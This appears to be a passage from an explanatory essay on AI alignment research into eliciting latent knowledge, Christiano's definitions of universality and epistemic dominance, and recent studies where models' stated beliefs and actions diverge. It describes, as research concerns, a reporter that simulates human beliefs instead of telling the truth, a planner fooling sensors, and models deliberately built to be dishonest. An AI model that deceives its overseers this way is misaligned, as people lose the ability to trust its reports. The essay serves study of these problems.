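Since the two reporters give the same answers to every training question, they have the same loss. But if people sometimes label cases wrongly, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes. The human simulator resembles the instrumental policy, except that its answers depend on what the trainer would believe rather than how the trainer would react. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a capable enough planner could fool those too.

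"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for solutions through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible world where the method would produce a human simulator. One such world is enough to reject the method. This is a demanding standard, and a method that fails it wouldn't necessarily be likely to produce a human simulator in practice. The report says it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Still, a similar failure has occurred on a small scale, when Farquhar and colleagues' probes learned an invented character's opinion instead of the truth.

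### Where the work stands in 2026

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding why it is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where they wrote the report, is still working on the problem. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC's follow-up to the report, aims to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay from cases where it only expects the video to look as if it does. ARC's job advertisement *Researcher (expression of interest)* still presents ELK as the organisation's overall agenda, and describes the recent work as formalising a kind of heuristic reasoning that could be used to analyse neural networks.

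Christiano has since come back to run ARC, and his *Returning to ARC* (2026) sets out the current plan. Researchers would find explanations of how a network produces its behaviour in training, use them to predict what it will do in new situations, and then use the predictions to improve the training. He gives the example that nobody can yet predict from GPT-5.6's internal workings how many randomly generated mathematics problems it will solve, so people have to run the model and count.

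The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

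Some other work under the same name addresses an easier problem. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use "latent knowledge" for information that a language model encodes but doesn't faithfully reflect in its output. People can check much of that information for themselves, as they could with the Volvo bus, whereas the ELK report is about facts they can't check. Similarly, in November 2025 Anthropic published tests of lie detection and ways of eliciting honesty on models built to be dishonest. This is useful practice, but someone who builds a dishonest model has a good idea of what it is hiding. Researchers are also studying whether the full problem can be solved, as the title of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) indicates.

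### Matching every reasonable reading

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what it would mean for an observer to learn everything a model knows. He avoids having to choose between the 16 or more possible definitions of what a model knows identified in the previous section.

He starts with the observer, a system A that answers questions. To find out what A believes, people ask it. Asking wouldn't work for a dishonest system or one that speaks another language, but the aim is an observer that people can use, so its beliefs count only if it can state them.

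Christiano interprets the computation C, which the observer has to understand, more generously. He considers every reasonable *belief ascription*, or rule for saying what a system believes given its behaviour or its workings, rather than looking for the one thing C "really" believes. One rule is to take its answers at face value. Another is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for its move to make sense. A third is to look at how the output depends on the facts. Under this rule, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 but would have output 0 had the number not been prime, it "knows" that the number is prime. The observer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any of these rules produces.

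The next step is to say what "at least as well" means. Being more accurate on every question is too much to ask, because even a badly informed system sometimes makes a lucky guess. Learning a true fact can also move some of an observer's other estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore brings in a judge. Let E stand for the judge's expectations, E1 for the observer's and E2 for those ascribed to the computation. E1 *epistemically dominates* E2 if

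E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is anything the judge might learn about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning it, and the right side is what the judge then expects the observer's estimate to be. In the simplest case the judge learns both estimates, and the condition requires it to adopt the observer's. "Nice" excludes properties that could cause paradoxes, for example when X is itself about what the observer will say.

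In an invented example, X is 1 if Bobby Paterson played in Love and Money and 0 if he didn't, and the judge starts at 0.5. There are two independent clues, A and B, which are right 80% and 70% of the time. The computation uses only clue B.

| Clue A | Clue B | Computation, using B | Observer using A | Observer using both | Judge, after seeing the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
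| Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| No | Yes | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| No | No | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The observer that uses only clue A is right more often than the computation but doesn't dominate it. In the second row, the judge multiplies the odds, (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7, which gives a probability of 0.63. The observer's estimate is 0.80, so the two sides of the condition differ, because the computation had a clue that the observer missed. An observer that uses both clues agrees with the judge in every row.

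Dominance requires more than a higher score. If Shlomi's alien dominated GPT-3, someone who had the alien's answers would gain nothing by also consulting GPT-3, or even by examining its weights.

No fixed observer can dominate every possible computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than the observer. Christiano therefore gives the observer more resources when the computation C is more complex, ideally only slightly more than C itself uses. He writes this observer as A[C]. A family of observers is *ascription universal* if A[C] dominates C for every C. Such an observer would be hard to trick. For example, if C proposes a computer design with a working hidden back door, A[C] knows about the back door too.

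The definition is demanding because the judge may trust a computation without understanding it. Suppose C searches through many programs until it finds one that labels thousands of pictures correctly, then uses that program on a new picture. The judge has good reason to trust the label, so the observer has to work out whatever the program implies about the picture. Training a language model is this kind of search on a huge scale.

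If C predicts the future by simulating every atom in the room where Alice is sitting, it may have beliefs about her under some reasonable ascription. The observer would then have to find the connection between atoms and people. Christiano hopes this isn't much harder than finding the simulation was, since the simulation already has to explain facts about people.

### Which readings count as reasonable

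Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. His rule of thumb is that the ascription mustn't itself do the hard work of finding the answer. This excludes the program that supposedly reads "Love and Money" from the digits of pi, because the answer actually comes from the program's own table of bassists. Harder cases require judgement.

A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its outputs alone, just as nobody can deduce its preferences that way, so the ascription determines what the system believes. Christiano's definition partly answers this, because it doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system believes. He would even let someone ascribe to an adding program beliefs about which sums please God. Arbitrary beliefs like these are no harder for the observer to dominate, since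 only the computation's work can make its beliefs accurate. But an ascription that added accurate information not found in the computation would make the observer's task harder, and only the word "reasonable" in the definition excludes it.

Different ways of ascribing beliefs to current language models do give different results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) had models move around a grid with walls, a key and a door, and asked them questions about the same situations. In three of its examples, the model correctly reports that a direction is blocked and then chooses to go that way, so its answer and its move imply opposite beliefs. To dominate the model, an observer would have to do at least as well as both its answers and its moves.

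*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that resembles Christiano's condition. The researchers ask a model how likely something is and, in a separate conversation, have it make a decision about the same case. They then check whether the stated probability and the decision together predict the truth better than the probability alone. If they do, and the model acts rationally, the model must have information that its stated probability leaves out. In Christiano's terms, its stated beliefs don't dominate the beliefs its actions reveal.

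Stronger models may do better on such tests. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred an underlying belief from many of a model's responses and compared it with a single probability the model stated. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance, but it was a much worse summary for weak models. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about a model by asking it, though it covers only beliefs that show up in the model's responses, not those that appear only in its hidden states.

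### Who judges, and who could pass

Dominance also depends on the judge, because an observer that knows less than the judge about anything can't dominate from that judge's point of view. One commenter pointed out that if the judge thinks of a random number, the observer fails because it doesn't know the number. Christiano didn't think the commenter's proposed fix would work. He imagined a question about one of two hard-to-estimate quantities, where only the judge knows which one is meant. An observer that knows both quantities still can't answer it.

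A judge can be wrong to trust an observer. Christiano accepts this because he means his definition of universality to remove a reason for expecting disaster, not to guarantee safety. Some of his designs limit what human participants can read, so that nobody can mislead them with strange inputs. To call such a design universal, he would have to evaluate it from the viewpoint of someone who knows less than we do. One commenter saw no reason to rely on that viewpoint. Christiano replied that someone who knows chemistry should still be fairly happy to learn that an AI looks safe to a person who doesn't, but he agreed that relying on the less informed viewpoint is a flaw in the definition. He would like to replace the judge with an account of justified belief, but doesn't see how to get one.

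Christiano considers two main designs for observers that might pass. In *debate*, AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In *HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The idealised versions assume perfect optimisation, so that a debater, for example, always finds the best argument. The practical versions use ordinary training but have more access to C. If C trains a neural network, the debaters might share its weights and hidden states throughout training.

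Christiano thinks none of his practical candidates is plausibly universal without an additional mechanism. Even the idealised ones may need extra safeguards, because a large team can behave badly in situations where each person alone would not.

Researchers could test a much weaker claim with existing tools. They could pick a language model and a few ways of reading it, such as its answers in a chat, its continuations of an article and the output of a probe. An observer with access to all three would answer a few thousand questions with known answers. If adding any of the three sources to the observer's answers improved predictions on new questions, the observer would have missed something. If none did, the observer would have matched the model on those three sources, although another way of reading the model might still reveal more.
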